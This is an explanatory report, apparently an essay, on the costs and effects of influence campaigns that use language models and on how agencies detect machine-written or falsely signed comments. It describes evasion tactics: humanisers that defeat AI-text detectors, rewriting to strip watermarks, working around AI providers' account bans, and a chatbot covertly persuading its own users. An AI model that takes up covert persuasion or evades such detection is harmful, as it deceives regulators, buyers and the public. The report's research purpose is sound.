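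In OpenAI's favour, its report calls the debate legitimate, acknowledges that concerns about energy prices already existed, and says the company found no evidence that the operation had shifted public opinion. A company that only wanted to discredit its critics would probably have emphasised the campaign's reach more.

The report also covers a second group of Chinese accounts, connected to a network on X that falsely claimed hackers had exposed ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI compares this to earlier attacks on mining companies. In 2022 fake accounts criticised Lynas Rare Earths over its planned processing plant in Texas, and later targeted a Canadian and an American company after announcements about new production in North America. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant both judged that the aim was to damage challengers to China's dominance in rare earths. The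 apparent beneficiary of these covert commercial attacks was a state.

OpenAI's finding about the false data-breach claims has some outside support, because X appears to have suspended a group of the accounts involved without OpenAI prompting it. The report cites no similar support for its account of the data-centre campaign, which OpenAI investigated while also being an interested party.

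## How do language models change what a campaign costs?

Most of the firms in the threat reports could produce as much text as they wanted, but few reached many people. Besides text, a covert campaign needs identities to speak through, data about whom to target and a way to reach them, and it risks exposure. A language model makes text much cheaper, but its effect on the other three needs and on the risk of exposure is smaller and harder to measure.

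### What a post cost in 2023

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) compares having people write every short social media post with having a model draft the posts and a person check them before publication.

For the human writers, Musser used press reports about Russian troll farms, where workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts in that time. Sampling at random from both ranges gave an average cost of 44 cents a post. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model, could write a post of about 40 tokens for a quarter of a cent. (Tokens are the fragments of words that models process and AI companies charge for.)

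When a person checks the model's drafts, the saving depends on how much faster checking is than writing and on how many drafts are usable. Musser had no data on how quickly propagandists check drafts and instead assumed, based on studies of programmers who used AI to write code, that checking was 2 to 10 times faster than writing.

On average, the language model saved money once about 25% of its drafts were usable. At 75%, it cut the cost of a post by about two thirds and saved roughly $3 million over 10 million posts. The inputs were so uncertain that the saving could have been anywhere from $430,000 to $9.4 million. A commercial campaign is likely to be much smaller than the state operations Musser had in mind. At the same rate, a campaign of 10,000 posts would save about $3,000, a small fraction of what Entergy spent on two crowds in New Orleans.

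### The price of a draft since then

In September 2026 OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Luna for 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026). Musser's 40-token post would now cost $0.00002 to generate, less than a hundredth of its cost with GPT-4. A million posts, each with a 500-token prompt describing the persona and the argument, would cost about $70.

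Competition keeps these prices low. Less than two months earlier, OpenAI had cut the output price of the previous Luna model by 80%, to $1.20, according to its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek charges RMB 4 (about 60 US cents) off-peak for a million tokens of output from its V4.1 Flash model.

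Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. But Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, use so many more tokens.

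This disagreement hardly matters to somebody running fake accounts. Even if Luna used 2,000 tokens of reasoning on every post, each post would cost only about a tenth of a cent. The model was already a tiny part of the cost in 2023, when Musser's operator spent most of the money on the person checking the drafts and would have saved less than a cent per usable post with free access to GPT-4.

### The cost of a usable message

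Musser's comparison reduces to a simple formula, with generation and review costs measured per draft:

cost per usable message = (generation cost + review cost) ÷ share of drafts that are usable

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A writer who earns $20 an hour and writes 10 posts an hour costs $2 a post. If the same person instead reviews 100 drafts from a language model an hour, each review costs 20 cents, and the cost of generating the draft is too small to matter. If 80% of the drafts are usable, each usable post costs 25 cents. The table shows how much this cost depends on the speed of review and the quality of the drafts.

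| Drafts reviewed per hour | 25% usable | 50% usable | 80% usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $4.00 | $2.00 | $1.25 |
| 60 | $1.33 | $0.67 | $0.42 |
| 100 | $0.80 | $0.40 | $0.25 |

The 25-cent figure is close to the best case because it assumes that reviewing is ten times as fast as writing, the top of Musser's range. That leaves the reviewer 36 seconds for each draft. If a more careful reviewer gets through 20 drafts an hour and rejects half of them, the campaign saves no money compared with writing by hand.

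Better models save money mainly because their text needs less human review. An operator who skips review pays almost nothing for text. Liang and Guo presumably skipped it in Shanghai, where they earned less than two US cents an article. But unchecked text can expose a campaign. Musser mentions networks of Twitter accounts that posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently because nobody had read it first.

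For many commercial campaigns, a language model should be compared with a template rather than with a writer who composes each message from scratch. LCX, for example, used a template for its net neutrality comments. A model costs about the same as a template but produces more varied messages. Musser acknowledges that the analysis leaves out this improvement in quality.

### Fake people cost more than their words

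Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they let somebody open an account. Vendors sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science*, tracked the daily price of this service in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

Over a year, the average price of verifying a fake account was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Worldwide, the average was $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Jerusalem Post.

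When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% with another. Platforms have learned to block many of the cheap virtual phone numbers, while a number on a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. If every attempt costs 26 cents, whether or not it works, a successful verification costs about $1.24 with the first provider and about 29 cents with the second.

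At those prices, Ostrel's contractor could verify two hundred fake homeowner accounts for between $60 and $250. But those accounts would be empty. To be believable, each one needs a history, some followers and posts about subjects other than water heaters. The contractor also has to replace any account that the platform removes.

Suppose a campaign runs 200 accounts that publish 50 posts each, and a $20-an-hour worker spends two hours on each account over the whole campaign. The accounts cost $8,000. If people write the 10,000 posts, the posts cost $20,000 and the campaign costs about $28,000, most of it for text. If a model writes them and a reviewer checks them, the posts cost $2,500 and the total falls to about $10,500, roughly three quarters of it for the accounts.

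The two hours are a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. With human writers, an account costs more than its posts only if it takes more than five hours of work. With a model, that threshold falls to less than 40 minutes. Musser left accounts out of the calculation but noted that maintaining them often costs more than writing the posts, even when people write them.

A model can do some of this work too, as Claude did for one of the operators Anthropic caught. But it can't give a new account a two-year history, so an operator in a hurry has to buy an older account. Indicator's *How much does a TikTok account cost?* describes a market in "pre-heated" TikTok accounts that already have followers. The main buyers hope to earn money from TikTok's shop or creator payments, so an influence operator must compete with them.

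Each letter to a regulator needs a different name, so the operator can't spread the cost of an identity over 50 messages. An operator who wants real signatories has to contact people until enough of them agree. CiviClick's outreach in Southern California produced roughly one message for every 25 people it contacted. If each contact cost two cents (another illustrative number), a signatory would cost 50 cents, twice as much as the text of the letter. That happens to be about what the broadband industry paid for each of its net neutrality comments, whose text cost almost nothing. The cheapest option is to use people's names without asking them, as most of the industry's contractors did.

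### Lists and readers

Targeting data ranges from a broker's list of homeowners to the voter records that BBS used in Malaysia. A language model makes these lists more useful, though no cheaper, because an operator can write separate messages to landlords, pensioners and plumbers at almost no extra cost.

Fake reach is also cheap. A 2022 study co-written by Anton Dek, who was also lead author on the *Science* paper, found that ten euros could buy about 90,000 fake views for a social media post, according to the University of Cambridge. Fake views may impress a client or help a post rise in a platform's rankings, but they don't persuade anybody directly. To reach real people, an operator has to buy advertising, pay a publisher or use an account with a following, and language models don't lower those prices.

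Campaigns against regulators avoid most of the expense of reaching an audience, because anyone can submit comments to a public docket for free. Someone who wants to discourage drivers from buying a rival's car has to pay to reach those drivers.

### What exposure costs

If Ostrel faced a 10% chance of a $5 million fine like Entergy's, its expected loss would be $500,000, almost 50 times what it spent on text and accounts. If using a model changed that chance by one percentage point, the expected loss would rise or fall by $50,000, far more than the $17,500 Ostrel saved on writing, so a one-point increase would wipe out the saving.

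It isn't clear whether using a language model raises or lowers an operator's risk of being caught. A model replaces writers who might talk to a reporter, and it leaves no template for someone like Kao to find. But the company that supplies the model may see the drafts and close the operator's account.

Musser assumed that an operator would need between half an hour and two hours to get around each ban. If 80% of drafts were usable, Ostrel's contractor would need 12,500 drafts to get 10,000 posts. If each draft had a 0.1% chance of detection, the contractor would lose its account about 12 times, which would cost roughly $310 in staff time. Musser estimated that AI companies would have to detect about 4% of drafts to drive operators back to human writers, and that bans would deter operators much less if they could download a model almost as good and run it themselves.

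These estimates count only lost working time, so they probably understate the deterrent for a commercial firm. When OpenAI banned Comm&Sense, it also published the company's name. That kind of publicity could make it harder for a marketing agency to win clients, though a government troll farm may not care much about it.

### Who saves the most?

Large companies probably gain the least from cheaper text. A client with the broadband coalition's budget would not have abandoned a campaign to save $17,500 on writing. Very small firms may not gain much either. A solar installer who wants to smear a local competitor might need only thirty fake reviews, which the owner could write in an evening without a language model. Companies between these two sizes might pay $10,500 for a campaign but not $28,000.

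Agencies with many clients can gain the most from language models. They can reuse accounts, lists and software across campaigns, but human writers have to start again for each client. If eight clients share the two hundred fake homeowners with no extra upkeep, the accounts cost $1,000 per client. The total per client is then $21,000 with human writers and $3,500 with a model and a reviewer. That is a cut of 83%, compared with about 63% for an operator with one client. But when campaigns share accounts, an investigator who finds one campaign may find the others, as happened with the Kenyan marketer's work for retail brands.

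Musser also expected private firms to adopt models faster than government offices, where a manager may gain status from having a large staff. The private agencies in the threat reports fit that prediction, but they are hand-picked cases. An agency doesn't have to pass the saving on to its clients, so some clients may still be paying the old price.

Price may not determine who adopts the technology. Musser notes that Russian operations made little use of faked video for years after it became possible, and suggests that ease of use matters more to propagandists than technical improvements. If that's right, a "write my letter" button on an advocacy platform may spread use of the technology faster than another price cut.

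### Was writing ever the bottleneck?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that the hard part of a disinformation campaign has always been distribution. In *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, they wrote that generative AI therefore gives bad actors "a cost reduction, not new capabilities". They made the same argument after the 2024 elections in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded that the large effects people had predicted for those elections did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

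The price of fake engagement supports them. In 2022, ten euros bought either 90,000 views or 200 fake comments, at about five cents a comment. Each comment cost a fifth as much as a reviewed post in the example above, and the price included the accounts. Clients who wanted only generic praise or abuse could therefore already buy it cheaply before ChatGPT.

The argument works well for campaigns against competitors, which have to find an audience. It is weaker for campaigns against regulators, where delivery is free. Those campaigns were short of people willing to sign, and a language model doesn't supply them either.

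The cost of text did limit traffic farmers, whose articles earned too little to pay a human writer. It also limited conversation. At $2 a reply, an operator would answer only the most important questions people ask its personas, but at a fraction of a cent it can answer all of them. A large enough drop in cost can therefore work like a new capability. Answering everyone may also help a campaign's posts spread, if people are more likely to share a post from somebody who has talked to them.

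## Do these campaigns change decisions?

Letters and posts help a client only if they influence officials, buyers or the wider public. The evidence is strongest for buyers, because researchers can compare sales. There is little evidence about officials, and much of it predates ChatGPT.

### Letters to legislators

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether American state legislators would answer letters written by a language model, an experiment they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, on these letters and had it write new ones. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators, choosing at random between the students'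 letters and the model's, and compared the reply rates.

Legislators answered the students' letters more often than GPT-3's, but only by about two percentage points. The reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health care. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the reply rate for GPT-3's letters was about four points lower.

Kreps and Kriner reasonably took a reply as a sign that the office found the letter credible, but an office can reply politely without changing its position. The study also compared two kinds of letter only with each other, not with sending no letter, so it can't show whether either kind changed a vote.

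The result is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3 made mistakes that a current model would rarely make, such as introducing "Rebecca Johnson" as a single father, but legislators now have far more reason than in 2020 to suspect that a machine is writing to them. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. A study described by the Social Science Research Council builds on the original, but surveys the public about whether AI-written mail makes people less inclined to contact politicians.

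### Why a thousand letters may count as one

Federal agencies seem to pay little attention to how many comments they receive. *Lost in the Flood?* (2019), a working paper by Steven Balla and colleagues, examined more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns during rulemakings at the Environmental Protection Agency between 2012 and 2016. The agency gave the campaigns a limited procedural response, but the researchers found no sign that they changed the substance of the rules. These were mostly form letters that organisations had asked their supporters to send, so the study doesn't directly test the effect of letters that look independently written.

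Comments can still change rules. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the policy succeeded significantly less often.

The law helps to explain this pattern. An agency has to answer every significant issue, but it can answer ten thousand versions of the same objection once. It also has to give reasons for its final rule, and the number of letters it received is a weak reason. Ostrel might therefore gain more from one good engineering study than from all its letters from fake pensioners. It would also gain more by using a language model to find new technical objections than to reword an old one, because the agency would have to answer each new objection.

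The volume of letters may have more influence through politicians. *Policy Influence*, by the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord, examines whether pressure campaigns help lobbying coalitions win, either directly or through the elected officials who oversee agencies. Larger campaigns tend to have support from more members of Congress, and coalitions with more such support win more often. But a controversial rule would attract both letters and politicians anyway, so this does not show that the letters attracted the politicians.

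Agencies also have a reason not to ignore the volume of comments altogether. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that genuine mass comments make agencies more democratic, because candidates can't anticipate every regulatory issue at election time. If agencies respond to fake comments by discounting all comments, people who wrote their own lose influence too.

A local board is a more promising target. Its members are often elected and can vote against a proposal because their constituents dislike it. They may also get so little mail on most subjects that a few hundred letters stand out. But they are close enough to their constituents to check whether they sent the letters, as the Forsyth County commissioners did with their pipeline emails.

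### What decided the South Coast vote?

The South Coast air district's board rejected the gas-appliance rules 7–5 after a campaign that produced more than 20,000 emails. The rules would have passed if two of the seven had voted for them, so the campaign could have changed the result without persuading the public or most of the board.

But board members had several other reasons to vote no. CalMatters (2025) reported that concerns about affordability mostly drove the decision. Some members also cited the federal prosecutor's threat to sue, according to LAist. Appliance manufacturers and utilities had lobbied against the rules for months. Local councils objected that the district's rebates of $1,000 to $4,000 an appliance would fall far short of the real cost (Community Forward Redlands, *Air board rejects proposed rules phasing out gas-powered appliances*).

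Supporters of the result disagree about who deserves credit. Matt Klink credited the emails he had organised. *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (Orange County Board of Supervisors, 2025), a statement by members of the air board, credited more than 250 people who "spoke out" against the rules. Neither account is strong evidence, because Klink was promoting his work and elected officials like to say that they listened to residents.

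The members' stated reasons don't settle the question either. A member persuaded by emails complaining about cost would probably talk about affordability rather than the emails, while one who had already decided could cite the number of emails as a pretext.

CalMatters reported more than 30,000 written comments. If that total includes all of the campaign's emails, they made up as much as two thirds of it, enough to give a misleading picture of public opinion. That share would not show that the emails changed any votes. To show that, an investigator would need to know how each member was leaning before the emails arrived. Comparing members who received many emails with those who received few could mislead, because a competent operator would concentrate on the undecided.

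We therefore can't tell from the vote whether the emails decided the outcome or changed nothing. But the board was closely divided, and part of the pressure on it came from a campaign in which some people disowned their letters.

### Paid conversations and unread posts

The largest persuasion experiments suggest that language models can change people's minds in conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with models that tried to persuade them, for an average of nine minutes per conversation. Across the conditions tested, the models moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move it by 15.9. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to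 one model, GPT-4o, remained.

The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims in a conversation, although the most persuasive versions also got more of those claims wrong. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, so an operator who has paid for detailed data on its targets gets little for the money.

Most influence operations publish posts instead of holding nine-minute conversations. In the same experiments, talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, a difference of 2.94 points. The message alone must have moved opinion by about seven points, which is still a large effect. But the participants were paid to take part. If 1% of people in a region read a post as carefully as they did and the rest never see it, average opinion there moves by about 0.07 points.

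Written messages don't always persuade the people who read them. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested letters to parents from an imagined future person or future child. Compared with a factual text, neither letter significantly increased support for climate policy or donations to a reforestation charity. The comparison group also read something informative, so the study shows only that the letters' storytelling added little.

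Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in a setting closer to ordinary life. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

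Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the estimated effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers had added features to encourage conversations about the economy. Those who did see it usually got a passing remark, and their opinions moved much less than those of people who had the full conversation. Users of the persuasive chatbot also rated it more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

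This experiment imitates an AI company that manipulates its own users, not an agency with two hundred fake accounts. But the agency faces the same problem and also lacks a product that people use every day.

Commercial campaigns may have an advantage over election campaigns because few people have firm opinions about products such as water heaters. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) summarises an experiment in which a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by only 3.9 points. People's views on an obscure rule should be easier to change than their views on a famous candidate, though it's also harder to get anyone to discuss the rule.

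### Getting supporters to sign

A campaign against a regulator can look for people who already agree and get them to write, without necessarily changing anybody's mind. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested this with real petitions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). British participants talked to a model for about seven minutes and could then sign by entering their name and email address on a separate website. In two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

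Most of the increase in signing came from people who already supported the cause, while most of the change in opinion came from people who didn't. The methods that changed opinions most also differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best of eight ways to change their views and the least effective at getting them to sign, although it still increased signing.

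This matters for advocacy platforms, whose main difficulty has been finding willing signatories. If a chatbot could get even five more people to sign for every hundred who talked to it, a vendor would have less reason to use names without permission. Letters signed with genuine consent could still be part of an influence operation if the campaign hid its sponsor. However, the participants were again paid for their time, and most people who get an unexpected text about a gas rule will not spend seven minutes talking to a chatbot.

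### Fake reviews and real sales

Fake praise increases product sales. *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (He, 2023) reports a study by He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio of about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. As a comparison group, the researchers used products whose sellers happened to recruit reviewers around March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, so those sellers got little for their money. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been unreliable because sellers often changed their prices and advertising while recruiting reviewers.

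Amazon gives the best-selling product in a category a sales rank of 1, so a lower number means higher sales. After sellers began recruiting reviewers, the rank number of products that escaped the purge fell by 31% relative to those that were caught in it. Part of that gap arose because the products caught in the purge were losing sales. When sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose by roughly 70%, which suggests that many customers had bought something worse than they expected.

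In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (2023), Akesson, Hahn and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 10,000 British consumers on a mock Amazon-style shop. Participants chose one of five products and had a chance of receiving it. Inflated star ratings made them 5.8 percentage points more likely to choose a product that a consumer group had advised against buying, a relative increase of 55%. Adding fake written reviews raised that likelihood by about six more percentage points. A warning about fake reviews reduced the harm but did not remove it.

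Praise for one product can hurt its rivals without mentioning them. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) used Amazon sales data and a survey of shoppers to model what would happen without fake reviews. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, they estimated that fake reviews raised the unit sales of sellers who bought them by an average of 27.2% and reduced honest sellers' by 4.4%. The size of these effects depends on the model's assumptions about how people shop, but their direction is hard to dispute when products compete for the same customers.

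The evidence on smears is much weaker. Gu, Cao and Fang (2026), in *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, studied 58 million reviews of apps in Apple's Chinese App Store from 2018 and 2019. After an app's fake one-star reviews doubled, its ranking improved by 9.2%, almost as much as the 11.1% improvement after fake five-star reviews doubled. They suggest that users recognised the fake complaints, which read differently from real ones, while the extra reviews made the app more visible.

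The study didn't assign reviews at random, so the fake reviews may not have caused the rise in ranking. Attackers may prefer apps that are already becoming popular. The reviews also predate ChatGPT. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that neither people nor machines could tell AI-written fake reviews from real ones. If sabotage backfired because the reviews were clumsily worded, attackers who use language models may avoid that problem.

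The effect on expensive purchases is uncertain too. Gu and colleagues found weaker effects for paid apps and suggested that people are more careful when they have more to lose. Akesson and colleagues found slightly larger effects for vacuum cleaners, the most expensive of their three products. Neither study covered purchases as large as a car or a heating system. The closest case is Wolf River Electric, whose customers cancelled solar contracts after Google's AI falsely reported a lawsuit. However, that claim came from a search engine they trusted, not an anonymous reviewer.

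### How large could the effects be?

The best argument for large effects is that an operator can choose whom to target. It can write to two undecided board members, show fake reviews to somebody about to buy, or contact supporters who only need a reminder to sign. Any of these could succeed without changing average public opinion. The most successful campaigns may also be missing from the record because nobody exposed them.

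The best argument that these campaigns have small effects is that even open persuasion with a large audience achieves little. Velez and colleagues compare their effect of 0.034 standard deviations to that of campaign advertisements on how voters see a candidate. A network of fake accounts with few followers should be less able to change opinions than a candidate who can buy television time. Officials also hear from lobbyists, lawyers and people they know, and a badly made campaign can turn them against the client.

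The evidence better supports small effects on public opinion. Large effects on sales are well documented for reviews that praise a product, but not for reviews that attack one. Even a small effect on officials could justify a campaign's cost. Suppose the efficiency standard would cost Ostrel $5 million and a campaign costs $10,500. The campaign pays for itself if it raises the chance of defeating the rule by about a fifth of a percentage point, which is far too small an effect for a study of rulemaking to detect. If the campaign also carries a 10% chance of a $5 million fine, it has to raise the chance of defeating the rule by just over ten points.

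## Can an agency recognise machine-written or falsely signed comments?

An agency that doubts a batch of letters can compare them with each other, test them for signs of AI, or contact the people who supposedly signed them. Comparison can show that the letters have a common source, and testing can suggest that a model wrote them, but neither shows whether the people named agreed to sign them.

### Matching the wording

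The simplest software ignores capitals, punctuation and spacing and groups comments whose remaining text is identical. It rarely groups comments wrongly, but it misses copies that differ by even one word.

Near-duplicate matching tolerates small changes. The software cuts each comment into overlapping runs of, say, three words and calculates what share of the runs two comments have in common. If two copies of a 100-word letter differ in every fifth word, each changed word alters three runs, so the copies share only about a quarter of the distinct runs they contain between them. MinHash, the method that Spangher and colleagues used to group federal comments, reduces each comment to a short list of numbers so that a computer can find likely matches without comparing every pair.

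Template comments are easy to find by searching for shared phrases. Max Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* illustrates the method behind the 1.3 million template comments on net neutrality with a sentence that has eight slots and three possible phrases for each. The template can produce 6,561 different sentences, but a search for its 24 phrases will find them all. A language model has no fixed stock of phrases and can change almost every run of words in a letter. Spangher and colleagues don't report how often their matching fails on text that a model has rewritten.

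Duplicate comments show that somebody organised a campaign, which is often legitimate. According to the Technology Policy Institute, 76% of the comments the FCC received on net neutrality in 2014 were easily recognisable form letters. Duplicates are better evidence of fraud when the names match as well as the text. In the 2017 docket, 7,568,949 comments consisted of the same sentence in favour of net neutrality, but the FCC chairman's office found only 50,508 different names and street addresses on them, Broadcasting & Cable reported, an average of 150 comments for each supposed person. A language model could have reworded the sentence for each comment, but the repeated names would still have been visible.

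### Clustering by meaning

Software can group comments that make the same point in different words by converting each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. Paraphrasing changes the wording much more than the embedding, so this method should work better than matching wording when a language model has written the comments.

Spangher and colleagues used embeddings to match the claims in comments with agencies' responses. On a scale where 1 means no missed matches and no false ones, embeddings alone scored 0.49, and adding a second model trained on examples raised the score to 0.69. These scores measure how well the models judge whether two passages concern the same point. Deciding whether two comments come from the same campaign is harder, because people who agree also say similar things. A cluster of 2,000 letters about the price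 of heat pumps could contain every letter from Ostrel's fake pensioners and many from real ones.

A mistake repeated across comments is better evidence of a common source than a shared opinion is. The South Coast emails that objected to an outdated version of the rules probably drew on the same material, though real people could have sent them.

Clustering may be more useful for answering comments than for policing them, since an agency has to answer each issue only once. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes that agencies group comments by issue, disclose how much weight they give to different kinds of comment, and flag near-duplicates from a single organisation. At least seven federal agencies already report using AI to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues.

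### The Medicaid test of 2019

In October 2019 Weiss tested whether a federal website would accept generated comments and whether people could recognise them. Idaho wanted to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and the federal government was taking comments on the plan. Weiss trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 18,896 comments about similar plans in other states, then read about 2,000 of its outputs and picked the 1,001 most coherent and relevant.

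A program submitted the generated comments over four days. The site appeared to block Weiss's computer after 897 comments, so the program sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. The generated comments made up 55% of the 1,810 the site received. Weiss put the cost at under $100.

Weiss then paid people online to sort a sample of the comments into human and generated. The 108 who had passed a screening test with more obvious examples were right 49.63% of the time, no better than guessing. They tended to answer "human", recognising 67% of the human comments but only 31% of the generated ones. More than half of those who saw the real comment "WORK REQUIREMENTS ARE ILLEGAL" thought a bot had written it.

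Weiss told the agency about the test on the first working day after the comment period closed and withdrew the comments. The result is dated because the test used hand-picked text from a model far weaker than today's. The readers were online workers rather than agency staff. But there is little reason to expect people to do better at recognising text from current models.

### Classifiers for AI text

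Software can find patterns that readers miss. Some detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because models tend to produce likelier words than people do. Others are trained on large collections of human and AI text. Both kinds produce a score, and the user decides how high it must be for a comment to be flagged.

Commercial detectors do very well on unaltered text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human texts and on new text from recent models, and neither made a mistake. But a detector that makes no errors on 200 human texts could still wrongly flag about 1.5% of all human texts, which would be 300 in a batch of 20,000 genuine letters.

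Rewriting makes detectors much less reliable. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on the abstracts of 642 academic papers. Neither detector flagged any original abstract from 2013–15, before writers had these tools. When a model improved the prose of an abstract, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results and GPTZero 38% to 49%. The researchers then ran the AI versions through a "humaniser", software that rewrites text to evade detectors, and both detectors missed at least 96% of them. An honest person who asks a model to polish a letter may therefore be much more likely to be flagged than an operator who uses a humaniser.

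An earlier study, *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), found a smaller drop in detection. GPTZero caught 94% of text from a DeepSeek model, 82% after ordinary paraphrasing and 52% after humanising. The results probably differ because the studies used different texts and rewriting tools.

Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, tested five detectors on prose from federal agencies, setting each one to flag 5% of the human texts. Four caught between 5% and 20% of humanised text, and the fifth, a general-purpose decision model called Jev, caught 57%. The researchers set these thresholds using the test texts, so an agency would probably get worse results.

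The table gives the share of AI text that each detector caught. The studies used different texts and thresholds, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Detector | Study | Text a model wrote | Human text a model rewrote | After a humaniser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | Karr and colleagues | 97% | 64–80% | Under 4% |
| GPTZero | Karr and colleagues | 84–85% | 38–49% | About 4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars | Earlier work cited by Wang and colleagues | 91–94% | 15–31% | Not given |
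| Jev | Wang and colleagues | Not tested | 73% | 57% |
| Four other detectors | Wang and colleagues | Not tested | 4–8% | 5–20% |

None of these tests used public comments, many of which are only a sentence or two long and give a detector little text to analyse. Writing style may also affect the results. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts but only 2% of recent chemistry abstracts. Theologians may use AI more, but Karr and colleagues also found that scores rose with long words and academic vocabulary.

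Humanisers can introduce errors into the text they disguise. Each of the 11 commercial tools that Wang and colleagues examined changed or dropped a number, name or quoted phrase in at least 35% of the documents that contained one. An operator who doesn't check the results could send an agency hundreds of letters with the wrong rule number, which would be a useful clue that the letters were machine-written.

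### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI provider adds as its model generates text. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two equal groups at each step, and the model slightly favours one of them. A reader wouldn't notice, but somebody with the key can count the favoured words. In a 200-word letter written by a person, about 100 words would come from the favoured groups, and a count of 140 would almost never happen by chance.

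A watermark can produce far fewer false alarms than a classifier. But it depends on the exact choice of words, so an operator can remove most of it by having a second model rewrite the letter. An operator who runs a downloaded model can also leave the watermark out.

California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to offer a free tool for checking whether their systems made or altered content, but only for audio, images and video, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), a bill analysis. The bill, which cites the South Coast emails as a reason for action, would let agencies use those tools to check whether AI was involved in a submission, but the tools would not help with written comments.

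### Why finding AI text does not find fraud

Suppose an agency has a detector that works even on rewritten text. The agency receives 10,000 comments, of which 500 (5%) are fraudulent and written entirely by AI. Of the 9,500 honest commenters, 2,850 (30%) had help from AI and 6,650 did not. The detector catches 95% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text.

It flags roughly 3,250 comments. Only 475 of them, or about 15%, are fraudulent. The rest are honest, including about 2,708 that AI helped to write and about 67 that people wrote alone. The table shows how these figures change under different assumptions.

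| Assumptions | Fraudulent comments flagged | Honest comments flagged | Share of flags that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 475 | 2,774 | 15% |
| The detector is perfect | 500 | 2,850 | 15% |
| Only 2% of honest commenters use AI | 475 | 274 | 63% |
| A humaniser cuts detection of the fraudulent comments to 4% | 20 | 2,774 | 0.7% |

Even a perfect detector does no better, because it also flags every honest commenter who used AI. It would be much more useful if few honest commenters used AI, but that is becoming less likely as the tools spread. If only the fraudulent letters go through a humaniser, a flagged comment is less likely to be fraudulent than one the detector passes. If Ostrel's contractor instead forges signatures on a template written without AI, the detector will miss almost all of its letters.

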